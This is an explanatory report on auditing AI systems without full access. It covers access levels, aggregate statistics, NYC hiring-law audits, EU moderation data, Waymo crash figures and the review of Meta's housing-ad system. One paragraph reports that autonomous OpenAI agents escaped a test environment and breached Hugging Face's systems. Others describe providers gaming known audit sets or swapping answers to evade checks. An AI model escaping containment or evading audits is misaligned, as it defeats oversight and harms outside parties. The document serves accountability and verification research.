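# Auditing AI systems without seeing inside them: aggregated data, outside testing and zero-knowledge proofs

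## What is checked, by whom, and with what access

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the company that runs it (the provider), in which an auditor checks statements about the system against evidence. Regulators order audits, companies commission them, and academics and journalists carry them out uninvited. The term comes from accounting, where an outside auditor normally gets to see a company's books. AI auditors often have to work without the weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does), the source code or the training data, because the provider keeps them confidential.

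### Claim, criterion, evidence, conclusion

Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or deny policyholders' requests for payment. Insurers call these requests claims, but we will call them cases because a claim in auditing is the exact statement being tested. The insurer keeps the model secret and makes two claims about it: it decides at least 95% of cases correctly, and it treats policyholders in groups A and B alike.

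Nobody can test either claim until "correctly" and "alike" have criteria. The criterion for "correctly" could be the decision that a panel of senior adjusters would reach after reading the whole file. A common choice for "alike" is the demographic parity gap, which for the insurer is the difference between the two groups' approval rates. If the insurer approved 8,200 of 10,000 cases from group A and 8,050 of 10,000 from group B, the gap is 1.5 percentage points, and the insurer passes under a criterion that allows two points. The counts are evidence only that the gap stayed within two points for those 20,000 cases, which is a much narrower claim than "the model is fair".

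The criterion has to exist before the audit starts. It can be a technical specification, a legal requirement or a voluntary ethical principle (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds no criteria for the most advanced general-purpose models that are both widely accepted and detailed enough to audit against. Insurance regulators are closer to having some. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported in December that the state's proposal would also require insurers to have mechanisms for halting unauthorized AI actions.

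The auditor, who checks the claim, may be a regulator, a reviewer the regulator appoints, or an independent body. The people who rely on the result, here the policyholders, usually see only the conclusion. Companies also have internal audit teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count these as independent. They also do not think that paying an outside auditor the same fee whatever the finding is enough to ensure independence, since the auditor may still expect future work to depend on a favourable finding.

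More independent auditors tend to have less access. Internal teams may see everything, while outside researchers mostly query the finished product, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But outside researchers and ordinary users often run into behaviour that never comes up in a controlled test.

### Access, from least to most

**Published statistics** are rates and totals that the provider chose, defined and calculated. An auditor sees the same figures as everyone else. The insurer's web page, for example, might show "95% accurate" and an approval rate for each group.

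With **aggregated data on request**, the auditor chooses the questions and the provider still does the counting. US state insurance regulators have a draft questionnaire of this kind, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool*. In the first exhibit, a company reports how many AI models it uses and how many are new or updated. Depending on the answers, regulators may then ask about governance, high-risk models and types of data. Minutes that NAIC (2026) published in August describe a twelve-state pilot of a similar instrument, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Some states used it within examinations they had already planned, others sent it as a separate questionnaire, and each could add its own questions.

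**Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a system and see its outputs. It lets the auditor produce evidence instead of receiving it, for example by testing the insurer's system with two invented cases that differ only in the policyholder's group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor's queries reach the same model, with the same settings, as the customers' do. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds two further limits. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so testing misses rare failures, and the auditor cannot separate the model's behaviour from the effects of the filters around it.

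**Partial internal access**, often called grey-box access, also lets auditors see some of what happens between input and output. They may see the model's probabilities or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. In the insurer's case, they could see the score behind each decision and distinguish a denial that just missed the threshold from one that was never close. Real audits often have this kind of access. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the cooperative audit of pymetrics, which makes software for screening job candidates, as grey-box. It also describes an audit of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud system in which the auditors had control over parameters and knew the system's learning goal.

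**White-box access** lets an auditor see the whole model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which show how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed), and train it further. The auditor can then look for the features that lead to a denial, or search systematically for inputs that produce a bad decision. Definitions of the access levels vary. Casper and colleagues reserve further training for white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows a simple form of it with grey-box access.

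Access to documents, source code and training data falls outside this scale. Casper and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access, and an auditor can have it without being able to run the model. The EU AI Act comes close to this arrangement. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can obtain the datasets behind a high-risk system, and its source code in limited circumstances, but normally have no right to test the model on new data.

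How much access an audit needs depends on the claim. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. One set estimated the demographic parity gap, which ranges from 0 to 1, of simple yes/no classifiers. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Giving the auditor access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, which the auditor can already see.

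The second task, tested on another set of networks, was to catch a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. With only the yes/no outputs, detection stayed at 0.50 however many queries the auditor made, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and access to all the hidden layers added roughly another 0.11. The exact figures should not carry much weight, because these were toy classifiers with five input features and a better method might detect more with the same access. The contrast between the two tasks probably should carry weight. An auditor who trusts the answers can measure the insurer's approval gap from outside, but no auditor can tell from "approve" or "deny" alone which case produced the answer.

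The terms of access also set how long investigators have and what they can examine. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators could address seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report.

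### Why both sides keep secrets

The provider's most obvious reason for limiting access is commercial. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can also work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns, and that people who evaluate several companies may carry know-how from one to the next. Even plain queries carry some risk, since outsiders have used them to extract training data and to train imitation models.

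Showing an auditor the insurer's training data would also raise a separate privacy problem, because the data would consist of medical reports, repair bills and bank details that policyholders did not provide for that purpose. Scaramuzza and colleagues point out that disclosing training data often conflicts with data-protection law and with contracts, so a provider might not be free to disclose it even if it wanted to.

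These are good reasons to stop material from leaving the provider's premises but weaker reasons to refuse inspection, because an auditor can work on site or through an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the model without releasing the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. They also describe as unsubstantiated Google's claim, made while lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

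Auditors also need to keep their audit set, the test cases on which they check a claim, secret. If the insurer knew which 500 cases the auditor would submit, it could have its best adjusters decide those cases by hand and leave the model as it was. Volkswagen did something similar, in a scandal that broke in 2015, with diesel engine software that behaved differently under emissions tests than on the road. Black-box testing makes the audit set hard to keep secret because auditors have to send the test cases to the provider's servers, where the provider can copy them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to run in secure environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests.

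### Three questions about any figure

The auditor receives a figure without seeing every step that produced it. Whether to believe the figure depends on three questions: did the provider compute it correctly, does it describe the model deployed to real users, and does it measure what matters? The answer to any two of these can be yes while the answer to the third is no.

The insurer's model got 9,120 of 10,000 cases right, an accuracy of 91.2%. The insurer left out 400 disputed cases, all of which the model got wrong, and reported 9,120 out of 9,600, or 95%. This is a failure of computation, and someone with the full records would find it in an afternoon.

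An insurer's calculations may also be correct but out of date, for example if it did them in March and replaced the model in June. Test results can also stop applying when the model stays the same but is used differently. Edin Imsirovic of the rating agency AM Best told insurance regulators that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, according to the NAIC minutes. He cited the UK AI Security Institute, which gave models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks and saw performance rise by 59% with no retraining.

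A figure can also be accurate and current but measure the wrong thing. If "correct" means matching the adjusters' past decisions, 95% accuracy shows that the model imitates the adjusters, including any prejudice they had. Equal approval rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose 80% of group A's cases and 90% of group B's deserve payment, and the model approves 80% of each. The gap in approval rates is zero, but the insurer is refusing at least one in nine of group B's valid cases.

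The table sets out how far each kind of access gets an auditor with the insurer's two claims.

| Access | Did the insurer compute the figures correctly? | Do they describe the deployed model? | Do they measure what matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | The auditor can check only that the numbers agree with one another | Rests on the insurer's word | The auditor can criticise the definitions, if the insurer prints them |
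| Aggregated data on request | The auditor can recalculate rates, but takes the counts on trust | The auditor can ask for counts by date and model version, again on trust | The auditor can ask for a better measure, such as valid cases denied in each group |
| Black-box | The auditor calculates new figures from fresh test cases | Only if the test queries reach the live system | The auditor chooses the cases, but needs a reliable source of right answers |
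| Partial internal | As with black-box access, and swapped answers become easier to catch | Still needs a link to the live system | Scores show which decisions were close |
| White-box | The auditor can rerun the model on the insurer's own cases, given the records | Still needs a link between the inspected copy and the live system | The auditor can look for features that stand in for group membership |

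The middle column improves least with more access. An auditor can know every weight in a file without knowing whether the insurer is using that file to decide today's cases. Cryptography could address the first two columns differently. The insurer could publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the hidden model, and then supply a zero-knowledge proof that this model produced the stated result, without showing the auditor the weights or the records. The last column requires judgement at every level of access, because someone has to decide that wrongly denied cases matter more than approval rates.

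### Evidence without unrestricted access as a research field

On 17 May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco for a workshop on the Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD). The research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted it alongside IEEE S&P, a computer-security conference. According to the organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the subject was how third parties can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure.

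The methods differ mainly in what the auditor has to trust. Confidential computing relies on chips that run software in a sealed environment and sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying that software. The auditor must trust the chip's maker, and current versions give limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need for that trust but require much more computing time. Historically, proving one run of a model has taken many orders of magnitude longer than the run itself, though the gap has narrowed over the past two years. Logging inputs and outputs, then rerunning some of them later to compare, takes less computation, but graphics chips can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Sensors that record a data centre's power use provide only coarse information, which may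 suit rival governments that want to check on each other without giving away commercial secrets.

The programme on the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), also includes tamper-resistant logs, formal verification (mathematical proof that hardware or software meets its specification) and fingerprinting, which tries to recognise a model from its behaviour alone. The page leaves open how well fingerprinting works against a provider trying to defeat it.

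Most of this work is about computation and the identity of the deployed model. The organisers single out proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful, since providers want to know if an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. There is less work on what to measure. One exception is a set-up presented by Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, which builds privacy tools. The developer does not share its model and the auditor does not share its tests, so the auditor can choose the measure and keep it secret. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined has tried its software for this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems outside production.

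## What published statistics and dashboards can show

If a company publishes how many people its system considered and how many it accepted, anyone can calculate the selection rate, which is the share accepted. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a hiring tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

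Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring procedure disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces much of federal workplace civil-rights law, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

The rule's federal standing is now uncertain. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and in June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective in January, though the law firm Ogletree noted that no final rule had yet appeared. Meanwhile, *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*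 (Allen and Timko) reports that California, New York, New Jersey and Illinois have recently written liability for unequal outcomes into their own law, and that some of them also adopted the federal guidelines.

The impact ratio and the demographic parity gap can give quite different impressions of the same decisions. The insurer that approved 82% of group A's cases and 80.5% of group B's had a gap of 1.5 percentage points and an impact ratio of 0.98. A hiring tool that advances 3% of one group and 1.5% of another has the same gap but a ratio of 0.5. The ratio also depends on which outcome it compares. Approval rates of 99% and 98% give a ratio of 0.99, but the second group is denied twice as often. Readers can calculate all of these measures if a company publishes the counts, but if it publishes only a ratio, they see only the comparison the company chose.

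### How a fair-looking total can hide unequal treatment

Suppose the insurer reports that it approved 500 of 1,000 cases from group A and 520 of 1,000 from group B. Group B seems to do slightly better, at 52% against 50%, and the impact ratio is 0.96, well above four-fifths. The same 2,000 cases can be split into easy ones, with complete paperwork and a small sum at stake, and hard ones.

| Cases | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio | Group with the lower rate |
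|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 180 of 200 (90%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.67 | B |
| Hard | 320 of 800 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.50 | B |
| All | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 0.96 | A |

Group B does much worse on both easy and hard cases. Its overall approval rate is higher only because 80% of its cases were easy, against 20% of group A's. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If each group had submitted equal numbers of easy and hard cases, and its approval rate for each type had stayed the same, the insurer would have approved 65% of group A's cases and 40% of group B's, a ratio of 0.62. A worrying gap in the totals can also disappear when the auditor compares similar cases.

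The auditor cannot tell from the totals which situation applies. That requires the number of cases decided and the number approved for each group, broken down by the factors that ought to affect the decision. For an insurer, these might be the type of loss, the size of the sum and the completeness of the paperwork. Providers have little reason to volunteer this breakdown. The US government, for example, obtained regular figures on Meta's housing advertisements through a legal settlement.

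The classes must be based on facts fixed before the model processed the case. If the insurer sorted cases by the model's own risk score, and the model gave group B scores that were too high, then comparing cases with equal scores would hide that bias. The auditor should also name the classes before seeing any results, because a provider with twenty possible breakdowns can publish the one that makes it look best. There is no natural point at which to stop dividing the cases. Splitting the easy cases further might change the result again, and each split leaves fewer cases in every cell.

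### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 probably gives the best evidence of what happens when a government makes companies publish such ratios. The city enacted it in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. The summary gives selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could post an impact ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might be violating the city's separate anti-discrimination law.

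Employers largely decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer that says it gives the tool's score and the interview equal weight seems to be exempt. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, whereas an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often has automated screening built in. Outsiders can't tell how many of the companies without a known audit are breaking the law and how many are exempt. In an earlier study, Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

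The researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports containing 116 audits, because the city keeps no central list. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the previous year's results by posting new ones at the same web address. For 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find only 13 follow-up reports from 2024.

The audит results depend on how one counts. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Counting each breakdown of a tool's results separately (such as by sex or by race) lowers the share to 23%. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios in 13 reports and found that 96% were above 0.8. These figures are compatible, because an audit with a dozen good ratios and one bad one counts as a problem in the first tally and as almost clean in the last. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were in results by race or by race and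 sex together, and none were in results by sex alone.

Outsiders can find some errors by checking the arithmetic in the published tables. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because its denominator is the highest rate of any group, yet 54% of the audits reported a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In other tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. The more serious problems concern people and decisions that the tables leave out.

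### Missing labels, small groups and pooled employers

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The law requires a count of the applicants with missing information but leaves them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much applicants with no recorded group could change the results. Suppose *n* known members of a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. The group's true selection rate is lowest, at *s*/(*n* + *x*), if all the unlabelled applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. It is highest, at (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*), if they all belong to the group and the tool selected them all. If 50 applicants of unrecorded sex are added to the 100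 women of whom 40 advanced, the women's rate could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.60. With the men's rate held at 0.5, an impact ratio reported as 0.8 could really be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

By this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the unlabelled applicants will rarely all belong to one group. The share falls to 28% if unlabelled applicants are assumed to have the same make-up as the labelled ones. Employers could narrow the range by publishing how many unlabelled applicants the tool selected, which the law does not require. If the tool had selected 20 of the 50, the women's ratio would be between 0.62 and 1.0, again with the men's rate held fixed.

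Even with perfect records, a single decision can greatly change a small group's impact ratio. If the leading group's selection rate is 50% and a tool selects two of five applicants from another group, the impact ratio is 0.8. If it selects only one of the five, the ratio is 0.4. The city lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically defensible, but it often leaves Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants with no published ratio. A vendor with several years of records could pool them to get large enough numbers, but this would mix old versions of the tool with new ones.

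The law also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that contains few or none of its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on the websites of JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all about tools from the vendor HireVue, that seemed to share the same underlying results. Pooling matters because employers set different cut-off scores, so the combined results may not reflect how any one of them uses the tool.

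The standard measure doesn't account for those cut-offs. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom score above the median. The impact ratio is then 1, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 18 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 2/18, or 0.11.

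When an employer has too little historical data, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups whatever the real tool does, so that audit provides no evidence about the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors using historical data may leave out particular periods as long as they disclose it, and that the rules do not specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm.

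### Who checks the published audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by waiting for complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Because complaints can fail to reach the department, a low number of them is weak evidence that violations are rare.

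The Comptroller also repeated one of the department's reviews, which covered 32 companies that had posted audits. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the data, where the department had found one problem. Both teams were reading published documents, so most of the difference presumably came from how carefully they read. The department had not used its formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

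The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. This account comes from Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

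Since then the department has gained more money and staff, a Research and Analytics Division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their automated hiring tools, but it mainly covers pricing, subscriptions and customer service. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The department is better equipped to check the audits than it was at the time of the Comptroller's review, but it is not clear that hiring tools are a high priority.

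### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a social media platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send the statement to a public database run by the European Commission. The largest platforms must separately publish regular transparency reports, with totals and the error rates of their automated moderation (*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023)).

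The database is much more useful than totals because researchers can do the counting themselves and choose how to break down the results, for instance by type of restriction or by whether a machine made the decision. *Automated Transparency* (2024) contrasts the database with the older reports, which covered six months or more at a time and gave little information about individual decisions.

Outsiders can also compare what platforms submit to a public database with what they say in their own transparency reports. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) did this for the first 100 days, during which eight large platforms submitted 353 million statements, or about 3.5 million a day. The study also checked whether the database entries made sense on their own. It found widespread inconsistencies, with X the worst of the eight. Some of the variation between platforms reflects real differences in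 what they host, but the study concluded that the reliability of the self-reported data was doubtful.

A mismatch like this means that at least one of the two accounts is wrong or that they use different definitions. Agreement would be weaker evidence of accuracy, since the same company writes both. The Commission has since tried to remove the differences in definition by requiring platforms to collect figures for their transparency reports under a common template from July 2025. The study's findings about X and the other platforms predate that change and may no longer hold.

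Even a flawless database of this design would record only the posts that platforms acted against, not the far larger number they left alone, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from it. A platform with twice as many removals as another may be stricter, or it may just have twice as many posts. Readers also cannot see decisions that a platform failed to submit.

### Driverless cars and the choice of comparison

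Driverless-car companies can naturally measure safety by crashes per mile driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes one of the most detailed safety dashboards of any AI system. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% fewer, or roughly 3 instead of 58.

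The crash rate for human drivers is easy to get wrong because it depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes, involving 10.5 million vehicles, and all vehicles together drove 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts its own cars' crashes is counting crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 would make a fleet that was exactly as safe as human drivers look about 1.8 times as dangerous. Waymo correctly uses the vehicle count for both its own cars and human drivers, although this also favours Waymo.

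Some streets are harder to drive safely than others. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a single national average would be misleading. Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive and publishes the results by city. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 expected from the human benchmark, but they had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes compared with an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%.

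Some of the adjustments require judgment. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate. Without that step, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, on the grounds that police data omit such vehicles too. When Waymo cannot get the police report on a crash in time, it records the crash as "unknown" for serious injury, which could make the count of 3 somewhat too low.

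Readers can check most of this. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and the company publishes the identifying number of every report it used, so researchers can repeat the calculation, though they must rely on Waymo for the mileage. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it shows whether the cars are safer than the current mix of drivers. Waymo has compared its system with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate cannot be calculated. Waymo says the dashboard is not meant to settle whether the cars are "safe enough".

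These statistics depend on complete crash reports. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging, the part for which the software was most clearly responsible. A table of injury crashes would have counted one crash whether or not the report mentioned it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

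## Recomputing a company's reported figures: Meta's housing advertisements

An outside reviewer can check a company's statistics by recalculating them from the underlying counts. From 2023, a settlement supervised by a federal court required Meta to supply such counts for its housing advertisements. The reviewer saw totals for each ad but no individual user's records, and it published its methods in unusual detail.

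### The settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and housing advertising. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes this as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Act. The Department objected to tools that let advertisers choose an audience by protected traits or find people who resembled their existing customers. It also objected to the algorithms that determined who within the chosen audience saw an ad.

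Meta denied wrongdoing and settled. It paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Act then allowed, stopped offering its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), according to the Justice Department's page on the case. In January 2023 the U.S. Government and Meta told the court in a joint letter that they had agreed on targets for the system. That agreement extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

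The VRS acts on Meta's advertising auctions. When Meta has room to show a user an ad, it scores each competing ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click or take another action the advertiser wants, then adding a rating of the ad's quality. An ad aimed at a mixed audience can reach mostly one group if those estimates are higher for that group. The VRS raises or lowers the bid to bring the ad's actual audience closer to the intended one. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model that chooses the direction uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap between the two audiences, but does not receive the user's race or sex.

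Every four months, Meta had to report its results to the Department and to a reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid and the Department accepted. The first of Guidehouse's five public reports, all titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, appeared in 2023.

### From one advertisement to a compliance figure

Meta starts with the eligible audience, which is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Each day it samples up to 6,000 of these people and adds up all the ads they saw in those 30 days. Each display of an ad is an impression, and the totals for each group are the potential impressions. Someone who saw 600 ads therefore counts twice as much as someone who saw 300. Meta then counts the actual impressions, the number of times it showed the housing ad.

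**Variance** is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of potential impressions and its share of actual impressions. The figures in this example are invented.

| Estimated group | Potential impressions | Actual impressions | Gap in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600,000 (60%) | 1,320 (66%) | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 180,000 (18%) | 320 (16%) | 2 points |
| African American | 140,000 (14%) | 200 (10%) | 4 points |
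| Other | 80,000 (8%) | 160 (8%) | 0 points |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 12 points |

Half of 12 is 6, so the variance is 6%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 6% of the impressions, or 120, from White users to Hispanic and African American users.

**Coverage** is the percentage of housing ads whose variance is no higher than a given threshold. The ad in the example counts towards coverage at the 10% threshold but not at 5%. The agreement set eight coverage targets, one for each combination of characteristic (sex or race), threshold (5% or 10%) and number of impressions (at least 300 or more than 1,000). The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For race at the 10% threshold, among ads with at least 300 impressions, the target rose from 69.7% to 80.1%, so about a fifth of these ads could still exceed the threshold.

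The variance can be low even when a small group is at a large disadvantage. In the example, African American users received 29% fewer impressions than their share of the eligible audience would imply. If a group made up 5% of the eligible audience and Meta never showed it the ad, the variance could be only 5%. The ad would pass the stricter threshold even though the group's impact ratio would be zero.

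Users report their sex in their profiles, but Meta keeps no record of their race. It estimates race by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines Census data on surnames with data on who lives in each postal area. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are White, 35% are African American and 5% belong to other groups, and that African Americans are four times as likely as anyone else to live in the user's area. Multiplying 35 by four gives weights of 60, 140 and 5. The estimated probability that the user is African American is then 140/205, or 68%. Meta assigns a user to a group if the probability for that group is above 50%. If it cannot determine where a user lives, or if fewer than 100 adults live in the area, it leaves that user's impressions out of the race figures.

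Meta then adds random noise to the race totals before calculating variance. This is a form of differential privacy, which calibrates the noise so that nobody can infer an individual's data from the totals.

### What the reviewer recalculated

Guidehouse received a table with one row for each housing ad, listing a coded identifier, the dates, the potential and actual impressions by sex and by estimated race, and Meta's own variance figures. The consultancy recalculated each variance from the counts, worked out the coverage and compared it with what Meta had reported. The results below, for ads with at least 300 impressions, come from the first report and the fifth, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

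| Coverage | Jan–Apr 2023: target | Meta's figure | Recalculated | May–Aug 2024: target | Meta's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% |

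The difference was zero in every row and for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. Guidehouse also found no difference for September to December 2023, when Meta came closest to missing a target. Meta's coverage for race at the 10% threshold was 81.3% in that period, against a required 80.1%.

This agreement proves that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. It is almost no evidence that the counts were accurate, because both calculations used the same counts. Suppose that in the invented example Meta had recorded 60 of the impressions shown to White users as shown to African American users. Meta and the reviewer would both have calculated a variance of 3%, and the ad would have been within the 5% threshold.

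A zero difference also doesn't show that the table is complete. For January to April 2024, Meta left out some housing ads that advertisers had also labelled as, for example, employment or credit ads. Guidehouse's figures still matched Meta's exactly because it had recalculated them from the same incomplete set. Guidehouse then added the missing ads and found that Meta still met its targets.

Guidehouse handled other known gaps by assuming the worst. In some rows of the May to August 2024 data, the total by sex and the total by race differed by more than 20%, mostly because Meta could not classify some users. Guidehouse counted all the ads in those rows as failing both thresholds, along with the few ads whose audience samples were far too small. Coverage for race at the 10% threshold fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. This kind of calculation is convincing for gaps that show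 up in the data, but it cannot account for ads or impressions that Meta never recorded.

### Tests on invented users

Guidehouse, the reviewer, had no individual records, so it could not check how Meta had produced the counts. For the fifth report, it therefore created 10 million synthetic users, with surnames and areas based on Census data, and 10,000 synthetic housing ads. Meta ran this data through its software, and Guidehouse did the same calculations separately. Meta's samples had almost exactly the same make-up as the full synthetic audience. Meta's and Guidehouse's race totals differed by at most about 0.02%, which Guidehouse attributed to the privacy noise.

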